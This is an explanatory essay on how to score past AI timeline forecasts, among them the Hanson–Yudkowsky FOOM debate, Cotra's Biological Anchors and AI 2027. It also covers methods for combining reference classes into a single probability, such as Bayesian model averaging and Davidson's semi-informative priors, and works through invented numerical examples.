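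People often disagree about what a forecaster said. Yudkowsky and one of his readers disagreed over whether Moravec's 1988 forecast was for 2008 or 2028. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an update from the AI Futures Project, gives the date as 2010 and adds that Moravec changed it to 2040 in 1999. People scoring the forecast can therefore pick the date that suits their opinion of Moravec, such as 2008 rather than 2028 if they want him to look foolish.

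A scorer should first choose the documents, list every claim in them that evidence now bears on, and write down what would count for or against each claim. Only after that should the scorer look at what happened and compare how likely each outcome was under each view. But in 2008 neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky attached probabilities to most of what he said, so the scorer has to guess the numbers, and one who prefers either view can choose numbers that favour it.

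### The debate of 2008

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong review, scores the debate in roughly this way. To avoid picking only the best or worst predictions, the reviewer took them all from the 700-page collection of the debate. The reviewer mostly kept claims that Hanson or Yudkowsky had affirmed several times and that could be checked against what happened in the following 15 years. Five of these claims seemed fairly easy to judge.

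Hanson did worst on Cyc, the project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. He admired the size of its knowledge base and expected serious AI projects to import it. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge about the real world. To test a program, he proposed replacing every English name inside it with a meaningless label and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well, but he thought Cyc could do little beyond some simple mathematics. The reviewer gave the point to Yudkowsky because the best AI systems don't need Cyc's knowledge, and noted that Hanson had partly backed down by 2011. One commenter still believed that hand-built programs were the only way to reach real AI and gave the point to Hanson, but that view gets harder to defend with each generation of language models.

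Yudkowsky also did better on whether AI would arrive before whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in detail and running the result on a computer. Hanson thought emulation was slightly more likely to come first. AI has since advanced a great deal and nobody is close to emulating a human brain, but the reviewer gave Yudkowsky only a little credit because both men had been very unsure about dates.

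Hanson's successful forecasts were about whether AI systems could share what they learn, which matters for locality because easy sharing makes it less likely that one system will pull far ahead. Yudkowsky had seen many incompatible designs at AI conferences and could hardly imagine two of them sharing knowledge. He thought even two copies of one design would have trouble. If each saw an apple for the first time and built further ideas on its own concept of it, they would in effect be thinking in different languages. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many forms and then converge, as cars did after the early steam-powered models.

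AI researchers did converge, first on neural networks and then largely on the transformer. The reviewer called Hanson the clear winner, pointing out that engineers routinely reuse one network's internal representations in another program, adapt language models to handle images, and sometimes merge two image generators by averaging their internal numbers, or weights.

Several commenters disagreed with the verdict. One was very surprised by it, because companies train nearly every new language model from scratch and can't copy what one has learned directly into another. A second also sided with Yudkowsky and thought anyone would be surprised by how much work companies throw away. Others answered that averaging works on language models that share a starting point and early training, and that a model can also learn from text written by another model.

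Later events favour Hanson on the practical question. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models it had made by training other companies' open models on text from its own reasoning model. The networks didn't need matching concepts of an apple, because they could all use written language. But this is closer to teaching than to copying, and Yudkowsky was right that copying between separately trained networks is hard.

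Yudkowsky also expected that improvements to one AI project would not help others much, since a change in one system's code would be of little use to a system with different code. The reviewer thought he was clearly wrong, because a better transformer or better chips would help with speech, images and text. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had meant an AI that finds a better way for itself to think. In a neural network, that improvement would lie in the weights, and one network's weight changes are nearly useless to another.

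This objection seems right about what Yudkowsky meant, and it makes the verdict less certain. The shared improvements in the reviewer's examples came from human researchers, many of whom published their work. Leading companies now keep much more of their work secret, and an AI that did research inside one of them would not need to publish anything.

The reviewer considered the last of the five claims the most important, or close to it. Yudkowsky held that progress in AI would come mainly from better algorithms. He guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996. Hanson thought AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods "more vigorously", and that new designs deserved little of the credit. The reviewer sided with Hanson. People usually date the current boom from AlexNet, an image-recognition network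 of 2012 whose basic methods already existed. Using graphics chips let its makers train a much larger network in about a week. The computing power in the largest training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020.

Commenters disputed this verdict most. One thought that sending today's research papers back to 2008 would have helped more than sending today's chips, because researchers need years to work out how to use extra computing power. Another pointed out that a modest language model can run on a laptop once it has been trained. The reviewer replied that such a model is much less capable than the largest ones and can't keep learning as a person does, so it isn't what Yudkowsky had predicted.

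According to figures the reviewer gave in the comments, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a fixed task 44-fold between 2012 and 2020, while the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of algorithmic progress in language models, all close to three- or fourfold a year. One commenter put the growth of computing power at about fourfold a year, so by these more recent figures, algorithms and computing power seem to have contributed about equally.

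The effects of hardware and new methods are also difficult to separate. In an Epoch AI article, a University of Chicago team reported that the largest past algorithmic advances had needed a lot of computing power to develop and test, and had not simply been scaled up from small versions. Hanson was therefore right that hardware was essential, but he gave new methods too little credit.

The reviewer declined to judge some claims, including one about how much an AI would need accumulated human knowledge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence that good design matters more than inherited knowledge. Hanson called it weak evidence, since he had always expected narrow tools to progress quickly. Language models, which learn from a large share of everything people have written, seem closer to what Hanson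 had in mind, and one commenter would have judged the claim in his favor for that reason. Since then, companies have also trained language models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which shifts the evidence back towards Yudkowsky's view, although those models still start from human text.

The reviewer also could not settle how many insights AI would take. Yudkowsky had said about ten, perhaps only one or two of them important, while Hanson expected thousands of small ones. The steady refinement of language models looked more like what Hanson expected. But if "few insights" means a simple design that can do many things, Yudkowsky's forecast did better.

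Yudkowsky has said that he argued for something like this in the debate, and that systems such as GPT-3 turned out to be even simpler and more general than he had argued. The reviewer searched the collection for "car" and "cortex", the key words of the remembered argument, but didn't find the argument. This is a good reason to score forecasts from documents rather than from memory, even when the person remembering is honest.

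| Claim, in Yudkowsky's favour | Verdict in 2023 | Evidence since then |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky | Stronger |
| AI comes before brain emulation | Yudkowsky, by a little | Stronger |
| AI systems can't easily share what they learn | Hanson | Stronger for teaching through text, unchanged for direct copying |
| Improvements to one project don't help others much | Hanson | Weaker, because companies publish less |
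| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Stronger that computing power is essential, weaker that new methods matter little |
| Inherited human knowledge is unimportant | Not called | Mixed |
| A few insights are enough | Not called | Still depends on what counts as an insight |

The reviewer thought Hanson's record was a little better overall, but that someone who gave Cyc a lot of weight could call it even. Some invented numbers show how fragile this result is. Suppose each of the five clearer verdicts triples the odds in favour of the winner's view. Hanson won three and Yudkowsky two, so the evidence favours Hanson by 27 to 9, or 3 to 1. But Hanson's two wins on sharing depend on the same event, the convergence on one kind of network. If they count as one win, the evidence is even, at 9 to 9.

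The reviewer also concluded that Hanson's rule of relying on vetted concepts had held up well. Hanson had used economic theory to predict that AI designs would converge and that rival projects would benefit from one another's advances. Yudkowsky had based his expectations about computing power on his own reading of human evolution, and they mostly failed. This is evidence for the rule, but there isn't much of it. The two economic successes overlap, and Hanson's view of hardware came from the lore of older AI researchers, not from growth economics. None of the verdicts tests his growth modes, so his record on standardisation gives a forecaster no extra reason to believe that the economy will one day double in weeks.

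### Biological Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, published a draft report that made much more precise claims and became known as Biological Anchors. The blogger Scott Alexander calls it the landmark forecast of its time in his review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra asked how much computation training a transformative AI would take with the methods of 2020, and when someone could afford it. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10²³ basic arithmetic operations to train.

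Nobody knew how much a transformative AI would take, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology and gave each of them a weight.

| Anchor | What it assumes training would take | Median estimate for 2020 (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a human brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 10³¹ |
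| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting weeks to years | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains did over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ |

The highest estimate is ten trillion times the lowest. Cotra then projected how quickly projects would increase their spending, computation would get cheaper, and better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Together these give the growth of effective compute. The forecast is the date when effective compute reaches the requirement, and the median was about 2050.

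Alexander thinks that most of this has held up. AI improved mainly through larger training runs, progress in algorithms acted like a multiplier on computing power, and Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. But by 2026 few people who followed the field closely still found a date in the 2050s plausible, and Cotra had already moved to 2040 in 2022. He therefore asked what had gone wrong between the assumptions and the forecast date.

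His answer draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in a later version of the model with measurements from Epoch AI. By Alexander's account, the forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew about 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which they estimated at 30% a year. The actual rate was closer to 200%, meaning the computation needed for a given result fell by about two-thirds each year.

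The effect is large because growth compounds. Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and the target at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. The number of years needed to close it is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| Forecast, with the measured growth in computing power | 4.7-fold | 17.9 |
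| Forecast, with the measured progress in algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
| Both measured values | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

(By coincidence, measured computing power alone also grew 3.6-fold a year.) Counting from 2020, the arrival date moves from about 2042 to about 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because her growth rates didn't stay constant. For instance, she assumed that better algorithms could reduce each anchor's requirement by at most two to five orders of magnitude.

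Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on Hernandez and Brown (2020), who retrained image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to three and a half years, because researchers can't work directly on an AI that doesn't exist yet, as they can on an image benchmark. She warned readers that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

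Cotra's adjustment explains less than half of the delay that the 30% figure caused. The paper's halving time of 16 months means progress of about 68% a year. At that rate, the trillionfold growth takes 18 years, which is 3.6 years less than at 30%. Using the measured rate shortens it by another five years, so Cotra would have been far off even if she had used the paper's figure unchanged. Alexander's explanation is that the paper measured an easy task, on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements, while progress at the frontier was faster.

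### Whether one number explains the error

Crox's calculation suggests that correcting this one number would not have been enough, although Alexander concludes that it would have brought the forecast very close. Crox used a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023 through Open Philanthropy. Davidson kept Cotra's way of estimating the requirement and added the effect of AI systems that help with research. When Crox changed only the growth rates, the model's date for full automation moved from about 2040 to late 2034.

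To reach 2030 or earlier, he also cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². He based this cut on his estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, and he called it the more debatable change. It replaces the biological anchors with a guess about current systems, so the 2030 date depends heavily on a number that Cotra's method did not produce.

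Even the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on what people choose to measure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that in 2023–2025, the computation developers needed to match an already achieved level of performance fell 16- to 60-fold a year, including improvements made after initial training. One critic replied that the result depended heavily on a few models whose developers had used far more computation than they needed. If someone had combined the 60-fold figure with the measured growth in computing power, Cotra's model would have closed the gap in about five years and forecast transformative AI for 2025, which was too early.

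Nobody had built the kind of AI being forecast, so Alexander judged the corrected forecast by comparing its date with what other forecasters believed in 2026. This is also a weak test of the forecast's success, because some of those forecasters had learned from Cotra and use variants of her model. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, has said that his work builds on hers, and that he put his own values into her spreadsheet at the time and got a median of about 2030.

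Forecasts can be scored more reliably when they concern quantities that people have measured. Cotra forecast the growth in spending and in the price of computation quite well, but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Her forecast of when transformative AI will arrive can't be scored yet. If the current median of informed opinion turns out to be right, her model will have done badly, because it gave less than a 10% chance to a date that early.

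### Objections to the method

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in 2021. He argued that evolution, brains and AI programs use computation in such different ways that you can't infer how much one needs from how much another uses. As an analogy, he noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody thinks AI had to wait until engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He expected the decisive AI to come from a method that didn't yet exist, at least if it took until 2040, and he suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He also cited Platt's law, a joke that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away.

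*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists enough forecasts for a rough test of the joke that advanced AI is always thirty years away. Moravec's dates were 22 years ahead in 1988 and 41 years ahead in 1999. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg both named the late 2020s, a little under 30 years ahead. Cotra's median was exactly 30 years ahead. The average is close to thirty, but the intervals vary too much to treat the joke as a law. If AI that can do most human work arrives around 2030, Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts will be the most accurate of these, though they are among the older and cruder ones.

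Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the funder that commissioned the report, answered that Yudkowsky had mistaken its purpose. Karnofsky read the report as a soft upper bound. If a project could afford to train AI by brute force in some year, somebody would probably have found a cheaper way by then, whether or not it resembled current methods. He therefore thought it did not matter much if evolution was wasteful. He also thought Moravec's forecast looked impressive for 1988.

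This is a fair defence of the reasoning, and an early arrival would not refute an upper bound. But treating the forecast as an upper bound makes the report much harder to prove wrong, and Cotra had said that her probabilities were best read as a rough central estimate. A scorer should use the reading the forecaster gave at the time. On that reading, the report's forecast date looks too late.

Alexander gives Yudkowsky a mixed score. No new method had replaced deep learning by 2026, and Alexander thinks the largest recent change, letting models do more computation while they answer a question, was too small to count as a new method. But he thinks Yudkowsky was basically right to argue that AI would come before 2050, either because deep learning worked quickly or because someone would invent something better. That forecast deserves less credit than one that picked a single alternative, because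 it could come true in two ways.

A 2026 rebuttal on LessWrong argued that Alexander had been too kind to Cotra, and that extra computation at answer time was just the sort of change Yudkowsky had warned about. Each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times the training computation of the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, yet progress sped up. A commenter replied that computation at answer time had given the field about two years of progress nearly for free, but that this could not continue for long because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

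The rebuttal is more convincing about the anchors. Alexander had noted that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so dropping all but the one based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The critic compared this to an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of gifts from aliens. Even if these cancelled out, a prime minister would still wonder about the rest of the forecast.

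Averaging several rough estimates works when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing. Multiplying five independent factors that are each wrong by a factor of two usually gives a result that is wrong by a factor of about five. But if one of the factors has nothing to do with the answer, the result could be wrong by any amount. Alexander says it is hard to tell whether the anchors worked as intended or Cotra was lucky, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

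### Forecasts that people are grading now

More recent forecasts are easier to grade because the forecasters planned for it. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon become far more capable than people. Early in 2026 the group compared the scenario with the events of 2025. It found that most of its descriptions of the year were on schedule, but that progress on what it could measure was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, a milestone two years into the scenario would take about three years to reach.

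This is a good score by the standards of the field, and it deserves extra weight because the forecasters published a figure that counted against them. But it mostly tests the early part of the scenario, in which people still do the research. The model behind the dates also assumed that the length of task an AI can do might double faster and faster, which early data can barely test. Suppose that on a steady curve each doubling takes four months, while on an accelerating curve the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Three doublings take 12 months on the steady curve and just under 11 on the accelerating one, and measurements of AI ability are too noisy to tell these apart. After 40 months, the steady curve has risen about a thousandfold, while the accelerating one has become infinite.

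The Forecasting Research Institute has found errors in the opposite direction. It collects forecasts from AI experts and from superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In a tournament it ran in 2022, the experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The experts' probability was almost four times the superforecasters', but both groups thought the result very unlikely. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its current panel is still substantially underestimating progress.

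Anyone who uses the panel's forecasts of benchmark scores should probably adjust them upwards. It is less clear that its economic forecasts need as large an adjustment, because an AI can pass a test long before it changes how companies work. The panel's record is also hard to connect to any particular concept, because an expert could have given the same low number by extending a slow trend, thinking of earlier periods of hype, or just being cautious.

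### Wrong concepts and wrong numbers

A forecast can fail because its concept is wrong or because someone put a bad number into a good concept. To tell which, a scorer can substitute the measured number and check whether the model then correctly predicts other results it wasn't adjusted to fit. Cotra used a bad number for the rate of algorithmic progress, but her idea that algorithms and computing power multiply together passes this test reasonably well, since the performance of AI models has kept rising fairly predictably with effective compute. Her anchors are harder to judge, because no one will know the true compute requirement until someone has met it.

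Yudkowsky's mistake about computing power looks more like a conceptual error. He had inferred from the small difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains that design matters far more than scale. Slightly adjusting a number would not have led him from that view to expect the training runs of the past decade. Hanson's mistake about Cyc was only partly conceptual. He was right that the AI programs of 2008 had too little knowledge, but wrong about how they would get more.

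A third kind of mistake is choosing inputs to produce a date that already seems right. One reader of Alexander's review suggested that if Cotra had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, social pressure might have led her to adjust another input until the date looked respectable again. Alexander doubted this because Cotra had only one suitable study to work from. But Kokotajlo got 2030 from the same spreadsheet, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people choose a date first and then look for numbers to support it. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his mind. Outsiders can't settle this, but they can ask forecasters to publish their inputs before calculating a date.

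Forecasters can also find out in advance which numbers matter. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed early on that Cotra's elaborate model depended on very few of them, and mentioned in passing how little evidence she had for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that she had entered key rates as single values when she should have used ranges. If she had let algorithmic progress vary between 30% and 200% a year, simple arithmetic like that in the table above would have shown the crossing time changing by more than eight years, and readers would have known where the forecast was weakest.

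### What the record can test

Every forecast scored here concerned a time when people did most of the research, so the record bears on an intelligence explosion only where the same causes would still be at work during one. Some of them probably would be. If the best AI needs an enormous number of chips, a small team in a basement can't build the system that starts the explosion, and Hanson's success on computing power counts directly against that version of Yudkowsky's scenario. That success would still be compatible with a version in which a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips pulls away from its rivals.

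Other verdicts may not carry over. Yudkowsky has since said that AI came to depend on huge amounts of computing power because of the "cognitive limitations of the researchers", not because of a basic fact about computers. The record neither supports nor refutes this claim, though it can sound like an excuse. The claim is about what better researchers would find, and we have only seen what human researchers found. He also expected progress to look ordinary until a threshold, so a run of ordinary years is little evidence of whether he was right.

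Davidson's model contains a similar untested number. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. Without any help from AI, crossing that gap would take about seven years at the growth rate Cotra expected and about four at the measured rate.

A forecaster can allow for this by discounting the record. Suppose someone starts undecided between Hanson and Yudkowsky and accepts the generous score of 3 to 1, which would put Hanson at 75%. If they also think there is an even chance that success before the loop starts is no evidence of who is right once it is running, they should average 75% and 50%, which leaves Hanson at about 63%. If the two verdicts about sharing are counted as one, he stays at 50%.

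## Combine the surviving cases into one probability

After these checks, a forecaster will usually still have several cases left, and they will imply different forecasts. The class of growth modes has only two or three members. There are more general-purpose technologies, but people did the research that improved them. The research equation describes the right process, but nobody has measured its inputs well. The forecaster can rely on one case and correct it, average several, or treat each concept as a hypothesis that gains or loses weight as evidence comes in.

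### Start from one class and adjust

The simplest method is the one in Kahneman's example of the basketball player's mother. It works when the reference class is good and the forecaster knows roughly how much to adjust.

Muehlhauser gives a more extreme adjustment in *Model Combination and Adjustment*. A diner expects to enjoy a Thai restaurant, then eats a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. The diner should now ignore the earlier forecast, because the fruit's effect on taste is large and well understood. In Muehlhauser's other example, the trend in single-processor speed had survived several changes of hardware, so an outside view would have extended it. But someone who knew how much energy chips used and how much heat they gave off could have expected trouble in about 2005, and the trend broke in 2004.

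When a reader asked whether anyone had predicted this, a researcher looked into it and reported in the comments that engineers had identified the main causes well in advance and had been quite accurate about when those causes would become serious. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that the trend would break, and the industry's published targets remained far too optimistic until 2007. Even people who understood the causes very well could tell which way to adjust a forecast but not by how much.

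The problem is worse for AI. A forecaster who starts from the case of electricity has to adjust for the chance that AI companies speed up their own research, and that adjustment could be negligible or could replace the original forecast. Yudkowsky, whom Muehlhauser quotes, also complained that people who rely on a single reference class give answers that are too specific, such as a forecast that the next growth mode will have a doubling time of between a month and a year.

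### Average several forecasts

Muehlhauser therefore recommends using several reference classes, weighting them by relevance, and only then adjusting for what the forecaster knows about causes. Statisticians call combining weighted estimates in this way model combination. A mistake in one class affects the combined estimate less, provided the other classes don't share it.

*Combining forecasts*, a post from a forecasting course, works through a numerical example. The question was whether the autobiography *Will* would be among Amazon's three best-selling nonfiction books that week. It had been first the week before and seventh the week before that. Six weeks of sales rankings provided four small classes.

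| Class | Books in the top three a week later |
|---|---|
| In the top three | 5 of 15 |
| First | 1 of 5 |
| In the top three, and in the top eight a week earlier | 1 of 4 |
| First, and in the top eight a week earlier | 1 of 2 |

The last class is the most similar to *Will*, but it has only two members. Weights chosen by feel gave an average of 30%. The post then derives weights from a formula:

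weight = 1 / (*σ*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1)).

Here *p* is the share of successes in the class, *n* is the number of cases, and *σ* is the forecaster's guess at how far the class's true rate might be from this book's true chance. The largest class gets about ten times the weight of the smallest, although it is less similar to this book. These weights, along with a correction because a book in first place should do better than a typical book in the top three, raised the forecast to 34%. Giving less weight to the first-place books, which are all also in the top-three class, raised it to 36%.

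A colleague then noticed that autobiographies often stay near the top of the list and that this one had been especially well received. The colleague's forecast was well above 50%, and the book did stay in the top three. One success doesn't show that 36% was wrong, but the work on weights had moved the forecast by only six percentage points, and these facts about the book moved it much further.

The formula also fails when every case had the same outcome, as in the kind of class that people propose for AI. Then *p* is 0 or 1, so the term for a small sample disappears and the class looks as if it had unlimited data. This would happen with Hanson's transitions, which all brought a speed-up, and with taw's prophecies, which all failed. One remedy is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before calculating the share. Two speed-ups in two transitions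 then suggest a probability of three in four rather than certainty. The rule corrects only for the small number of cases, not for a class whose definition already includes the outcome.

### Treat each concept as a hypothesis

The weights in an ordinary average stay the same until the forecaster changes them. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) describes Bayesian model averaging, in which each weight is the probability that a model is the correct one, given the evidence so far. After each new event, the forecaster multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave that event, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

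All the numbers in the following example are invented. "Sharp acceleration" means that technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years of AI taking over nearly all research. The probabilities based on each concept all have to be for this same event, because an average of forecasts about different things is meaningless.

| Concept | Starting weight | Chance of sharp acceleration if the concept is right | Contribution |
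|---|---|---|---|
| Growth modes | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| General-purpose technology | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Research feedback loop | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.295 |

The forecast is 29.5%. Now suppose that AI companies hand over much more of their research to AI for a year, but measured progress doesn't speed up. Someone who classes AI with electricity would expect this, so its probability under that concept is 0.9. The probability is 0.7 under growth modes, since a new mode might start later, and 0.6 under the research loop, because a shortage of chips could hide an effect for a year.

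| Concept | Chance of the observation | Starting weight × chance | New weight | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth modes | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.109 |
| General-purpose technology | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.029 |
| Research feedback loop | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.117 |
| Total | | 0.77 | 1 | 0.255 |

A disappointing year lowers the forecast by only four percentage points, to 25.5%, because such a year was possible under all of the concepts.

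A forecaster with more confidence in the research loop might start with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The observation lowers their forecast from 43% to 40%. The two forecasters started 13.5 points apart, and after seeing the same evidence they are nearly 15 points apart. It would take four independent observations of this strength to bring the more optimistic forecast down to 29%, about where the other one began. The starting weights therefore matter much more than any single observation of this kind, and they deserve most of the forecaster's effort.

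The earlier checks are the best source of those weights. A concept deserves more weight if it has predicted data it wasn't built from, and if its causes clearly operate in AI research. But evidence already used to set a weight can't be used again to update it. Evidence changes a weight more when the concept makes a risky prediction. If the research loop had implied only a 5% chance of the disappointing year, its weight would have dropped from 0.3 to about 0.02, and the forecast would have dropped to 19%.

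### A forecast built from several classes

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used both averaging and updating to estimate the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He was estimating when AGI would arrive, but the method would be the same for estimating how fast progress would be afterwards. He deliberately ignored how close AGI seemed to be, and based his estimate only on how long and how hard people had tried to build it without succeeding.

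He began with Laplace's rule. If AI research started in 1956, it had gone 64 years without success by 2020. The rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But it would also have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

Davidson kept the structure of the rule and replaced the 50% with a much lower "first-trial probability". If this is 1/*N*, his preferred version gives a chance of 1/(*N* + *n*) for the next year after *n* failures. With a starting value of 1/300, the yearly chance after 64 failures is 1/364, which gives about 4% by 2036. He used four reference classes to choose the starting value.

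| Class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more aggressively 1/300 | Weakly |
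| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The conjectures had the best data but resembled AGI the least, the same trade-off as with the bestseller. Davidson didn't find a formula useful for combining the four classes. He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

Years may be a poor measure of effort when a field is growing, so he also tried using researchers' work, which gave 8% by 2036, and computing power, which gave about 15%. His final forecast gave each of the three measures a starting weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI. The result was about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave from 1% to 18% by 2036.

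His updates show the same pattern as the invented example. Suppose first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1,000 start with equal weights. After 64 years of failure, the weights are 39% and 61%, which lowers the forecast for 2036 from 5.2% to 4.4%. The forecast would be 8.9% using 1/100 alone and 1.5% using 1/1,000 alone. Updating the weights on 64 years of evidence therefore changes the forecast much less than choosing one starting probability over the other.

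One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of the report, called the approach useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" that anyone could sensibly assign a probability. Davidson had argued that the forecast doesn't depend on taking the trials literally. When he modelled AGI as a series of steps, the chance of success in a given year was much lower at first, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the simpler model's. This is a good answer about the mathematics, but the starting value is still a matter of judgement, as Davidson acknowledged.

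The larger problem is that the method treats the years in which AI learned to do a good part of a leading company's research the same as years in which nothing happened. Davidson calculated that if nobody had built AGI by 2025, his forecast for 2036 should fall from 8% to 4.6%. He offered this as a starting point for people to update with other evidence, and a great deal had accumulated by 2026, so 4.6% is not a sensible current forecast.

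People who wanted to combine Davidson's model with others had to choose weights again. In a review of published forecasts, Epoch AI rated it the best of the outside-view models and Biological Anchors the most compelling of the inside-view ones. Biological Anchors had a median of 2052 in that review, meaning a 50% chance by that year, while Davidson's figures imply 8–20%. Equal weights give a combined chance of 29–35%. A weight of 80% on Biological Anchors gives 42–44%, and a weight of 20% gives 16–26%. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls that Davidson's later take-off model gave a significantly shorter timeline than either. If so, Davidson produced both the longest and the shortest of the three timelines.

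### How combinations go wrong

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time, over the range that informed people might defend, and recalculates the forecast each time. The results for the invented example follow.

| Input changed | Values tried | Forecast after the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights, in the order of the table above | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 13% to 40% |
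| Chance of acceleration under the research loop | 0.2 to 0.8 | 19% to 33% |
| Chance under growth modes | 0.3 to 0.8 | 20% to 29% |
| Chance under general-purpose technology | 0.01 to 0.15 | 23% to 31% |
| The observation | Counted twice, or ignored | 22% to 30% |

The analysis can also expose mistakes in how the forecaster built the list, such as counting related classes as independent. Suppose someone lists the farming and industrial transitions as separate concepts and gives each the weight of 0.2 that growth modes had. After rescaling, the starting forecast rises from 29.5% to 35% without any new evidence. The sign of this mistake is that several classes share members, data or a causal story. Merging them and recalculating shows how much of the forecast came from the repetition.

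Forecasters can also keep adding classes until they like the answer. Someone who finds 29.5% too high could add the dot-com boom and earlier periods of excitement about AI, give them a combined 40% of the total weight and a 5% chance of acceleration, and get just under 20%. This is hard to spot in the finished forecast because each addition might be defensible. A dated list of classes can expose it if the late additions all push the estimate the same way. Removing each class in turn shows which ones the answer depends on. It is better still to settle the list before calculating anything.

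The weights in the example add up to 1, so they give no probability to a concept nobody has thought of. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* calls a problem "M-open" when people know that the true model isn't on their list and can't write it down. Forecasting an intelligence explosion is surely such a problem. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) warns that Bayesian averaging can then put nearly all its weight on a few models. When that happens, the forecaster becomes confident in a poor concept because the others on the list did worse.

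Statisticians have two remedies. A comment on *Model Combination and Adjustment* describes work by Monteith and colleagues (2011), who noticed that Bayesian averaging often did worse in practice than cruder methods. They attributed this to its assumption that exactly one model is correct, so they gave weights to mixtures of models instead, which beat the cruder methods in their tests. A mixture makes sense for AI, since research could speed up inside companies through the feedback loop while the rest of the economy adapts as slowly as it did to electricity. The other remedy, stacking, uses the weights that best predict cases held back when the models were fitted. Nobody can do this for an intelligence explosion, because there are no past cases to hold back.

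A forecaster can at least reserve some weight for an unlisted concept. With 10% reserved, the starting forecast in the example ranges from 27%, if the missing concept rules out a sharp acceleration, to 37%, if it guarantees one. The 10% that Davidson assigns to AGI being impossible covers only one kind of omission.

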